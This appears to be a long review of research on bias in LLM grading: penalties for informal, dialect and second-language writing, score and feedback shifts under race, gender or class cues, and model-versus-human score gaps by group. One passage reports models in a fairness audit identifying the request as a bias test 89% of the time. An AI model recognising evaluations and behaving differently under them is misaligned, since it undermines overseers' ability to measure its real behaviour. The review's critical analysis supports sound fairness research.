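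Access to some form of AI is no longer the main divide between students in Britain. A 2025 survey that Corsi and colleagues cite found that 92% of undergraduates used generative AI, and 88% had used it in preparing assessed work. AI polishing would more likely favour students who can pay for better versions or are more skilled at using them, and disadvantage those who obey a ban. It might also help second-language writers by removing errors that would have lost them marks. We don't know which effect is larger, because no study here compared the marks of richer and poorer students with and without such help.

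## Do models mark down informal, dialect or second-language writing?

To test whether polished wording affects the marks LLMs give, researchers have changed the wording of answers while trying to keep the content the same. In one experiment essays lost up to two points out of ten, and in another the marks hardly changed. The evidence on dialects such as African American English is less direct, because the main experiments asked models to judge the writer rather than mark the work.

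### One answer in four versions

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers in standard academic English to 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 argumentative essay topics. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in casual language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one algebra answer, the casual version began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version included "2x is becoming 8".

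Two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the 60 original and 180 rewritten answers from 1 to 10. The rubric covered correctness and completeness. The prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

The rewritten essays lost marks anyway. The table shows the average loss in points.

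| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant effect. The exception was Qwen, which took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing (p = .017). Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as the task becomes more subjective, and they advise schools to use LLM grading only for objective work.

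The paper also reports some very large effect sizes, with Cohen's d reaching 4.25 for Llama on informal essays (0.8 usually counts as large). Here d is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so it becomes very large when nearly every essay loses the same amount. Because the scores are whole numbers, the published figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The high d therefore reflects how consistent the penalty was, and the average loss was still the 1.90 points shown in the table.

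Twenty essays are enough to establish such a regular loss, but twenty mathematics answers are too few to rule out a penalty in mathematics. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off the informal versions, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 0.3 points to a loss of about 1. The original answers were also all good, with reference scores between 7 and 10. Odd phrasing might lower the score of a half-right answer more, because the grader has to work out what the student meant.

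We can be less sure that the essays kept their content. Jadhav and colleagues wrote every version themselves and report no independent check. Rewriting an answer in slang can leave an equation unchanged, but it can easily drop a qualification or a connecting step from an argument about social policy. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms reduced a model's grading accuracy more than typos did, and some of the replacements had changed the meaning of the answer.

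Formal register can also be part of what an essay task measures, and many ordinary essay rubrics give credit for an appropriate style. The prompt here excluded register from the marking, so the deductions broke the instructions. We don't know whether teachers with the same instructions would have made similar deductions, because Jadhav and colleagues assigned one reference score to each question and did not have people mark the separate versions. If teachers had also taken a point off the informal essays, Llama's excess penalty would be 0.9 points instead of 1.9.

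### Why an instruction to ignore style may fail

The anti-bias instruction did not remove the penalty. It may have reduced it, but Jadhav and colleagues did not run the same prompt without the instruction to check. They suspect that the models' association between style and quality is too deeply ingrained for a prompt to override.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied what happens inside 25 small base models when they score answers from a Taiwanese test of English for college students. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no training in following instructions. The researchers had another model spoil one quality of good answers at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. They then compared the scoring models' internal activity for the good and spoiled versions to find a pattern that corresponded to each quality.

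In the longer writing tasks, the models' internal patterns for grammar, vocabulary and other qualities were partly distinct. But when the researchers artificially strengthened one pattern, the score changed by nearly the same amount whichever one they chose. On an answer with spoiled grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern moved the score only slightly more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern. Across the criteria, the advantage of strengthening the pattern for the spoiled quality was about 2% of the effect. All these qualities therefore seemed to affect the score through the same internal mechanism.

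If large commercial graders work the same way, it will be hard to make them ignore grammar through an instruction without also affecting the rest of the mark. This is an inference, because the largest of the 25 models had about 10 billion parameters, a seventh the size of Llama 3.3 70B, and changing a model's internal activity differs from giving it an instruction.

### Spanish words and spelling mistakes in real essays

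Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, started from real student work. They took 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 from the ASAP competition and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score them from 0 to 100 "based on content, ignoring language errors". A program then inserted one of four features:

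- spelling errors
- Spanish nouns, such as "Tierra" for "Earth"
- Spanish words that resemble the English ones, such as "océano" for "ocean"
- mixed phrases, such as "en la Earth"

Each feature appeared in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the places where it could occur. GPT-4o also scored the unaltered essays a second time, which showed how much its marks vary when the essay stays the same.

All four features lowered the average mark relative to this second scoring, and heavier changes generally lowered it more. All 16 comparisons were statistically significant, but with nearly 6,000 essays even a trivial difference would be significant. Meng and colleagues give the sizes of the losses only in charts. Spelling had the strongest effect, partly because a 20% spelling change altered a fifth of all the words in an essay, while a 20% noun change altered only a fifth of the nouns. The result does not show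 that one spelling mistake lowers a mark more than one Spanish noun.

Among the lowest-scoring essays, average scores rose slightly after most kinds of change. This rise reflects regression to the mean, which also complicates the evidence on scale compression. Scores rose less for the altered essays than for the unaltered ones, so the changes still had a negative effect.

Marks for these weak essays also became more erratic. After the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with their Spanish cognates, one essay's mark rose from 15 to 60 and another's fell from 45 to 0. These are extreme cases from a group of 1,767, and GPT-4o scored each altered essay only once. Still, bilingual students who are learning to write might get less reliable marks as well as lower ones, and average marks don't show the loss of reliability.

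Meng and colleagues warn that Spanish inserted by a program may not resemble bilingual students' writing. Their experiment also does not show whether there are scoring gaps by first language on real test essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) examined that question by comparing a model's scoring errors with its predictions of each writer's demographics.

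### Tests where language should not count

Objective subjects may be less safe from this bias than the mathematics results suggest. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) studied 116 short physics answers by Grade 9 students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut cannot hear a colleague shouting in space until their helmets touch. An expert gave each answer a score of 0 to 2 for physics and a separate score of 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and nine smaller programs trained on marked answers then scored the physics alone.

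Among answers with the same expert score for physics, the grading systems were more likely to underrate those with weaker language. Each one-point drop in the language score multiplied the odds of underrating by between 1.3 and 3.9, depending on the system. The effect was in the same direction for all 11 systems but statistically significant for only five, and the results are not independent because every system marked the same 116 answers. Most systems were no more likely to overrate a well-written answer than a poorly written one.

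Feser and Tschisgale did not edit the answers, so something else that tends to accompany weak language could have caused the low scores. Noise in the expert's scores could also produce a false link, as it can with CSD, because students with weaker language tended to understand less physics. But two experts agreed closely on a sample of the answers, so noise is unlikely to explain much of the link.

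Earlier research, some of it on the same astronaut task, found that language also influences physics teachers when they assess understanding. The evidence on whether it influences models more than human markers is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite a 2026 study in which LLMs gave more weight to linguistic features than human raters did, and a 2025 study that found no difference in the accuracy of content scores between native and non-native writers.

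A scoring system designed to disregard writing quality can come close to doing so. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* tested how misspelling and simpler wording affected such a system's scores, from 1 to 5, on 545 answers from a test of skills such as teamwork. Randomly changing 30% of all characters left the text barely legible but lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. Rewriting the answers from about a tenth-grade reading level to below a fifth-grade one lowered the average from 3.11 to 3.00.

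In this system, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series checked each answer for specific behaviour, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a formula fitted to human ratings turned the findings into a score. Style may have mattered so little because no model was asked for an overall mark, though the models were also newer than those that Jadhav and colleagues tested. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Their simplified answers were still in standard English, so the result may not extend to slang, dialect or the grammar of second-language writers.

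### Judgements of dialect speakers

The best-known work on dialect is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers adapted a 1960s method in which listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and rate the speaker. They gave 12 versions of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

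The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs, and they assigned speakers of the dialect lower IQs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. None of these tasks involved marking schoolwork, though the IQ judgements come closest.

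Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigerian English. They gave ten open models a sentence supposedly written by a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured the probability the models assigned to words such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of that person. Their university publicised the work in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (27 November 2026), which referred to more than 500,000 "AI judgments", though these were word probabilities rather than decisions.

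Each of the 260 sentences came in four versions with the same meaning. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were roughly 17% more probable after African American English and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, but 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety. (The paper says that models penalise the formal variety as the relationship becomes closer. Its own figures show fewer negative adjectives in all three settings. The supposed penalty comes from averaging the results for negative and positive adjectives, although a drop is good news for one and bad news for the other.)

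These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji compared them with the shifts between trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and one who likes blue, and the shifts for dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. Pidgin raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, which looks more like a general disturbance in the probabilities than a stereotype. A language model produced the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them. Abdullah and Orji say that such probabilities correlate weakly with what models do in practice.

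Newer models still handle dialects unequally. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that models including GPT-5.5 reasoned less accurately about questions in African American English than about the same questions in standard English. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, report a systematic preference for standard English in six models. An LLM grader with these tendencies might misread a dialect answer or treat its grammar as a mistake, but neither study measured marks. To measure them, researchers would need student answers with the same content in both dialects, marked by people who know African American English. Spoken accents would need a separate test.

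### The training-data explanation

Jadhav and colleagues propose that models penalize informal essays because of their training text. In that text, formal writing comes largely from books, news and academic papers, while much of the informal writing comes from social media and casual forums. A model could learn to associate informal wording with poor content, and might then give a lower mark to an essay that is informal but well argued.

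The way developers filter training data may matter too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes how many filters use Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters, some of which use a language model to rate quality, treat African American English. A filter that removes informal text gives the model fewer chances to associate such text with bad content, but the model might then mark informal essays down because they differ from the text it was trained on.

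Abdullah and Orji offer some evidence for unfamiliarity as an explanation. The varieties of English that their models predicted least accurately also received the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of .92. But that correlation is based on only four varieties, and one of them, standard American English, has a score of zero by definition.

Other evidence points towards learned associations. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that models and humans formed similar impressions of people who use unconventional spellings. The models had learned the standard spellings, and experiments with invented words showed that deviation from the norm alone could not explain the similarity. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that neither random noise nor dialect in general accounted for the stereotypes about African American English. Both studies concern judgements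 of people, so they only indirectly support learned associations as an explanation for marks.

The essay results only partly fit the explanation. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that Qwen's more multilingual training may have reduced its penalty for non-native phrasing. That penalty was a third smaller than Llama's, but Qwen's penalty for informal language was smaller by slightly more than a third, so the results show no special benefit for second-language writers. Informality also doesn't explain every penalty for wording. Hedging is common in academic prose, yet *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that in simulated job interviews, models rated hedged answers 25.6% lower on average than equally good answers without hedging.

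The bias could also enter later in training, when developers often use reward models to score a language model's replies so that it learns to give the kind people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues point out in *Rejected Dialects* that unrepresentative human preferences can introduce new biases here. Yang found that reward models scored isolated words from African American English higher than standard ones but penalised full passages in the dialect, though the penalty varied with the task and the model.

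Researchers could directly test whether models mark down informal writing because they associate it with poor work or because they are less familiar with it. They would train two copies of a small model on equal amounts of formal and informal text. The informal passages would be as accurate and well argued as the formal ones in the first copy's data, but worse in the second's. Both copies would then mark formal and informal versions of the same essays. The first copy should take off fewer points for informality than the second if the association causes the penalty, and about the same number if unfamiliarity does. Marking the essays again after training with a reward model would show how much that stage adds to the penalty.

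## Do marks change when the model is told who the student is?

Unlike dialect and spelling, a student's race, family income or school is not part of what the student wrote, so the mark should stay the same when only that information changes. Researchers have tested this with scores since 2023, and more recently with written comments. Some studies found gaps of several points and others found none, partly because their designs differed.

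### Race labels and school descriptions

*Implicit bias in large language models* (Warr, Oster and Isaac, 2024; preprint November 2023) reports an early experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, social class and type of school. Prompts that mentioned race produced higher scores than a control prompt, but scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. Descriptions that only hinted at background had more effect. *BAIS*, Mishra's summary of the study, describes substantial score gaps between students labelled as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools.

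Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, found that the word "Black" raised scores while "inner-city school", a phrase Americans often associate with Black neighbourhoods, lowered them. They suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid biased replies when a prompt mentions race, but say they cannot prove it. Such training could change how the model responds to the word "Black" without changing its associations with certain schools. Outside education, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, where models could pass direct tests of social bias and still show it indirectly.

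Another possible explanation is that the model has learned that students at elite schools get better marks on average, and treats the school as evidence about the essay. Warr, Oster and Isaac call the effect implicit racial bias, but an elite private school and a struggling public one also differ in wealth and academic reputation. The lower mark is unfair either way, because the passage was the same.

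The bias was also more likely to appear when the student description changed within a single chat. A teacher who describes several students in one chat might therefore get more biased marks than one who starts a new chat for each student. Zhou and colleagues also recommend separate sessions, because earlier grading can influence later grades.

### One word about music

Teachers rarely tell a chatbot a student's race, so Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, hinted at it in the student's writing. In a short paragraph about preparing to study, the student walks around with either rap or classical music playing. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. After readers objected that classical music might signal something other than race, the team repeated the test with country music in place of classical.

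| Model | Classical | Rap, first test | Country | Rap, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 82.80 | 83.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 78.29 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 83.90 | 85.06 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 80.79 | 80.47 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 79.76 | 81.42 |

All five models gave the classical version a higher average, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.74 points was statistically significant. Claude's comments also differed, with a reading level of grade 9.2 for the classical fan and 8.3 for the rap fan. (The post reports the same pattern in every model's comments, but Gemini's were slightly harder to read for the rap fan.)

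The effect disappeared when country music replaced classical. If the models had been marking down rap, country should have scored higher than rap, as classical did. Classical music seems to be the exception, perhaps because the training data contains many claims that it is good for the brain. Warr and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that classical music's special status itself has racial roots.

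The two rap columns give a rough idea of the noise. GPT-4o's average for the rap version rose by 1.56 points between the tests, more than the 1.20-point gap between its classical and rap scores. All the scores come from variants of one paragraph, so fifty repetitions can't show whether the effect would occur in other essays.

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a third-grader's essay 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as White and 0 when it described the student as Black. Hardy shows only one reply to each prompt, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. Hardy points out that a teacher may also ask only once, which is a good reason to worry about unstable marks but doesn't show that the racial label caused the difference here.

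### Social class in mathematics answers

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026), a conference paper, tested whether signs of wealth affect mathematics marks. In one version of the work, the student's family shopped at Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, and the problems mentioned a Tesla and violin recitals. The other version replaced these with the discount chain Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras, the Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday. Four of the six answers were correct in both versions, so the right mark was 67%. Each of eight models graded each version 30 times, for 480 gradings in total.

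The version with signs of lower income scored 1.41 points lower on average (p = .016), but almost all of the gap comes from two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked it 10.17 points lower and GPT-4 Turbo 2.13 points lower. GPT-4o mini marked it 1 point higher, which was not significant. The other five models showed no difference because they gave both versions full marks, even though a third of the answers were wrong. Their results aren't evidence of fairness, because a grader that misses every error can't penalise one student's errors more than another's.

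A missing digit, rather than class bias, may explain Gemini's large gap. In the paper's sample problem, the Whole Foods answer ends in "$23.03" and the Dollar General answer in "$23.0". This may be a misprint, but if the models received the shortened answer, a strict grader could have marked it wrong. Each of the six answers is worth 16.7 points, so marking this one wrong in 61% of runs would produce the whole 10-point gap.

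### Adding a student's details to the prompt

A second conference paper, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026), used writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each student's text out of 100 with and without demographic details, and with and without a rubric. Adding the details raised scores by 2.22 points, while adding the rubric lowered them by 3.04. When the models were given both, scores did not differ significantly from when they were given only the text.

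The researchers interpret the rise as a possible overcorrection in favour of marginalised students. Their figures give little support for that, because White students gained 1.73 points and Hispanic students 1.75. Black and Asian students had no significant gain, but the paper reports no direct test of whether their gains differed from those of other groups. The researchers also did not swap the labels, so each group's result also reflects its members' writing. The original data lacked family income and religion, so the researchers had to simulate them.

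If nearly all students' marks rise when the model is told who they are, the model is marking less severely. This becomes unfair if a teacher describes some students and not others, for example by mentioning background only when a student is struggling.

### Different comments on the same essay

The evidence for an effect on comments is stronger. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Each essay went in with no description of the student and then with 12 different descriptions, including race, gender, disability and motivation. The researchers looked for words that were significantly more common under one description than another. These are some of them:

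| Description | More common | Less common | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | White |
| Hispanic | English, formal, family | evidence, argument, reasoning | White |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy | example, data, explain | Male |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning | No description |

The 20 words most typical of comments to "Black" students made up about 2.9% of the words counted when the label was given, up from about 1.0% with no description. Some of this rise was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words from the same comments. But they kept only words that stood out in more than one model, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise. The typical words for race and gender labels depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24–38% were the same for an essay about community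 service and one about a landform on Mars.

The prompt also asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, which encouraged the models to use any description of the student. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts were smaller and less consistent.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested gender cues in six models. In two experiments with 600 essays, it measured how far apart two sets of comments were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

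In one experiment, researchers swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the comments of all six models, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.26 and 0.29. The reverse change had no significant effect on the same measure. In the other experiment, the essay stayed the same and the prompt described its author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. Comments for John and Emily differed significantly with GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19). Comments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no sign of a difference (p = .88 or higher).

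Du and colleagues also asked for comments twice on unaltered essays and found no comparable shift, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But some swaps changed an essay's content, as when "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls", and comments that repeat those words will differ for that reason alone. John and Emily also attend different kinds of school, so gender may not explain the whole effect.

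The distance between two sets of comments doesn't show which students got better ones. Du and colleagues report that female students got more directive comments and male students got more encouragement to make their own choices, but the measured difference was small. In a sample of GPT-4o mini's comments, the rate of wording that supports a student's independence was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex.

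Unequal comments can be unfair even if the scores are equal, because students use comments to improve. Suppose two students hand in the same essay and both get 3 out of 6. One is told that the argument needs evidence and an answer to objections, while the other gets praise and some spelling corrections. If both follow the advice and the rubric rewards argument, the first student will probably get a higher mark next time, even from an unbiased grader, partly because of the earlier comments.

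Tanya Baker, head of the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, told The Hechinger Report of a similar worry, that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Some tailoring is reasonable, since knowing that a student is still learning English can help a teacher choose what to explain, but knowing a student's race doesn't help with that. Neither research team gave the comments to students, so the effect on learning is an inference. Human teachers may be no fairer. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers gave minority students more praise and less criticism.

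### Experiments that found no difference

*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* reports a test by UPchieve, an American charity that offers free online tutoring. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read transcripts of tutoring sessions and estimated each student's score on a standardised mathematics test. Their errors did not differ significantly by race (p = .883 for GPT-4 Turbo and p = .549 for Claude).

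UPchieve compared real students rather than swapping labels, but its sample was too small to be reassuring. It selected 66 sessions, and the published statistics imply that each analysis used only about 45, divided among five racial groups. Asian students had the least favourable average relative to White students, though the uncertainty was large. UPchieve also noticed that the models tended to treat students as bad at mathematics if they said they were, whether or not it was true. This could disadvantage students from cultures that value modesty.

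Larger studies with null results come from outside education. *Invisible Filters* (2025) put names that signal gender, region and caste on Indian job-interview transcripts. Region and caste had no significant effect on any of the four scores. Gender had small effects on two of them, but these disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

The most informative null result comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a preregistered name-swap study of hiring, lending and medical triage. In Martin Lukk's earlier *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in their three settings. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models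 rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications at a time.

The 36 planned comparisons covered three fields, three question formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and female against male). No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). That is about 0.04 standard deviations, well below the 0.10 that testing programmes treat as a concern for subgroups.

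The study was less precise for rankings. In hiring, a larger follow-up sample ruled out a penalty for Black names as large as the biggest ranking effect in Lukk's study, but the lending and triage samples could not rule out one that large. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by adding artificial biases of known size to the triage rankings, and it reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

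In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models using both explicit labels and names, and similarly found that none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point out of ten, though estimates for opioid decisions were less precise.

These results make it less likely that a name alone has a large effect on a recent model's rating. None of the three studies used student work, so it is still uncertain whether the same is true of marking.

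### Why the results differ

**Number of comparisons.** When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. With 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%. Vohra and Ravikiran correct for this, so a lone positive result among 36 would need a p-value below about .0014. In lending, Black names scored 0.045 points higher, and the published interval implies a p-value of about .002, which misses that threshold. A study that made only this comparison could have reported it as a finding. Mishra and colleagues compared scores and reading levels for five models and report no such correction.

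**Model version.** GPT-4 Turbo favoured the student who seemed more privileged in both the music and the mathematics experiments, while GPT-4o showed no significant score difference in either. Jadhav and colleagues cite research on student selection in which even the direction of bias changed between versions. The newest models named in the scoring experiments above, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are much older than those Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so model age may partly explain why the education studies differ from the null results.

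**Direct and indirect cues.** Studies differ on whether indirect cues reveal more bias than direct labels. The ChatGPT 3.5 results suggest that they do, but in the feedback experiments by Tan and colleagues, direct labels had larger effects than names. Young and Matthews found no surviving difference with either, and cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. A name is also a weak cue if the model doesn't associate it strongly with a group. Photographs may work differently from both labels and names. *Implicit Biases in Large Vision–Language Models in Classroom Contexts* (Baldwin, 2025) found that ratings varied with a teacher's race and sex.

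**Rating and ranking.** When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They never gave that answer to the open question when applications were shown singly, which is closest to how most schools would mark. But when it was an option in a multiple-choice question, they chose it between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. In rankings of applications of varying quality, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

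Even a careful experiment can accidentally compare different work. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but they traced it to a scheduling error that had paired those names with weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the difference was 0.01 points.

### How often a grader would see these cues

None of these studies measured how often real graders receive information about a student's identity. Sarah Sparks spoke to a Texas teacher who built her own AI writing coach and avoids giving it details about individual students (Sparks, *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, 2026). But Du and colleagues note that training in how to write prompts encourages teachers to supply context. Learning platforms often hold records of students' language status and past achievement, and a grading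 tool connected to one might receive them without the teacher's knowledge.

Names can also reach a grader by accident. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) had to remove names and email addresses from students' code, its output and the file metadata before releasing two sets of computer-science exams. Personal essays contain other cues about the student, such as their family's religion or the music they like, and GPT-4o can sometimes infer a writer's first language from the essay alone.

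## Do scores on real essays differ from human scores by group?

An LLM grader may treat groups of students differently even when nobody tells it who wrote an essay, because groups differ in how they write. Researchers check for this by comparing model scores with human scores on essays from actual tests and classes. Two of the largest comparisons found lower marks for Asian American students and for East Asian learners of English. Most others found small gaps or none.

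### Asian American students

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the raters' scoring guide but no scored examples, and neither the raters nor the model had information about students' race. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, but the figures here come from a June 2024 draft that the researchers shared with The Hechinger Report.

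Human raters gave the essays an average score of 3.7, while GPT-4o gave them 2.8. The gap was largest for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from the model. That is a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students. These rounded figures differ by 0.2 points, but The Hechinger Report puts the difference at a quarter of a point, so rounding may hide part of it.

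The essays come from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 essays by American students. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations between 0.81 and 1.20 points on seven other PERSUADE topics. If the topics here are similar, the extra loss is about twice the 0.10 standard deviations that testing programmes treat as a concern for a subgroup.

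Scale compression could fully explain why GPT-4o placed Asian American students only 0.4 points above the overall average when the raters placed them 0.6 above. These students were the strongest writers in the sample, and GPT-4o gave only three 6s, while the raters gave 732. If a grader's scores rose by two-thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, any strong group's lead would shrink by the same proportion. That is milder than the compression Corsi and colleagues found in university marks. Comparing Asian American students with others who had the same human score would show whether compression explains the whole difference.

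The other groups' equal losses of 0.9 points may be less fair than they look. One reader of the article calculated that GPT-4o's marks were 73% of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for White students, which implies human averages of about 3.3 and 3.9. If GPT-4o had compressed marks evenly across the scale, the group with the lower average would have lost about 0.2 points less than the other. Either the compression was mostly at the top of the scale, or Black and Hispanic students got lower marks than White students whose essays the raters judged equal, but the figures are too heavily rounded to tell which.

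Older scoring programs sometimes erred in the opposite direction, so a finding about one scoring system is a poor guide to another. A 2012 study found that e-rater gave test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did on TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. Some of these test-takers may have memorised well-constructed paragraphs that human raters could see were off topic. A system from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, also scored Asian Americans' answers about a reading passage higher than human raters did.

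### First languages in TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) examined 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The grader was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that Gayed had fine-tuned (trained further) on 480 essays with human scores. Those essays were on two other topics, so all eight TOEFL topics were new to the model. Its accuracy hardly varied between topics.

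Two or more ETS raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5, but the public data include only a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma scored the essays in half-point steps. Within every band, it gave higher average scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was smallest among the low essays, at 0.21 points, compared with 0.33 among the medium ones and 0.30 among the high ones.

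These gaps put some essays in a different score band. Of the essays that ETS had rated high, Gemma rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. Of the essays that ETS had rated low, Gemma gave a higher rating to 52% of those by speakers of European languages and 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

But essays in the same band can differ in quality. The high band contains essays worth 4, 4.5 and 5. ETS put 61% of the German speakers' essays in that band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' high essays probably include a larger share of 5s. Even a fair grader would then give the German speakers a higher average within the band. The same reasoning applies to the other two bands.

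A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. It assumes that each region's human scores follow a bell curve fitted to its share of essays in each band. For the European languages, 7% of essays were low, 49% medium and 43% high, compared with 15%, 63% and 22% for the East Asian languages. The third column below gives the gap that would appear if a grader copied the human scores exactly.

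Noise in the human scores adds to the gap, because high marks are more often due to luck in a lower-scoring group. The last column assumes that 80% of the variance in human scores reflects real skill and that the grader measures that skill perfectly.

| Band | Gemma's gap | Gap from copying human scores | Gap from measuring skill perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
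| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

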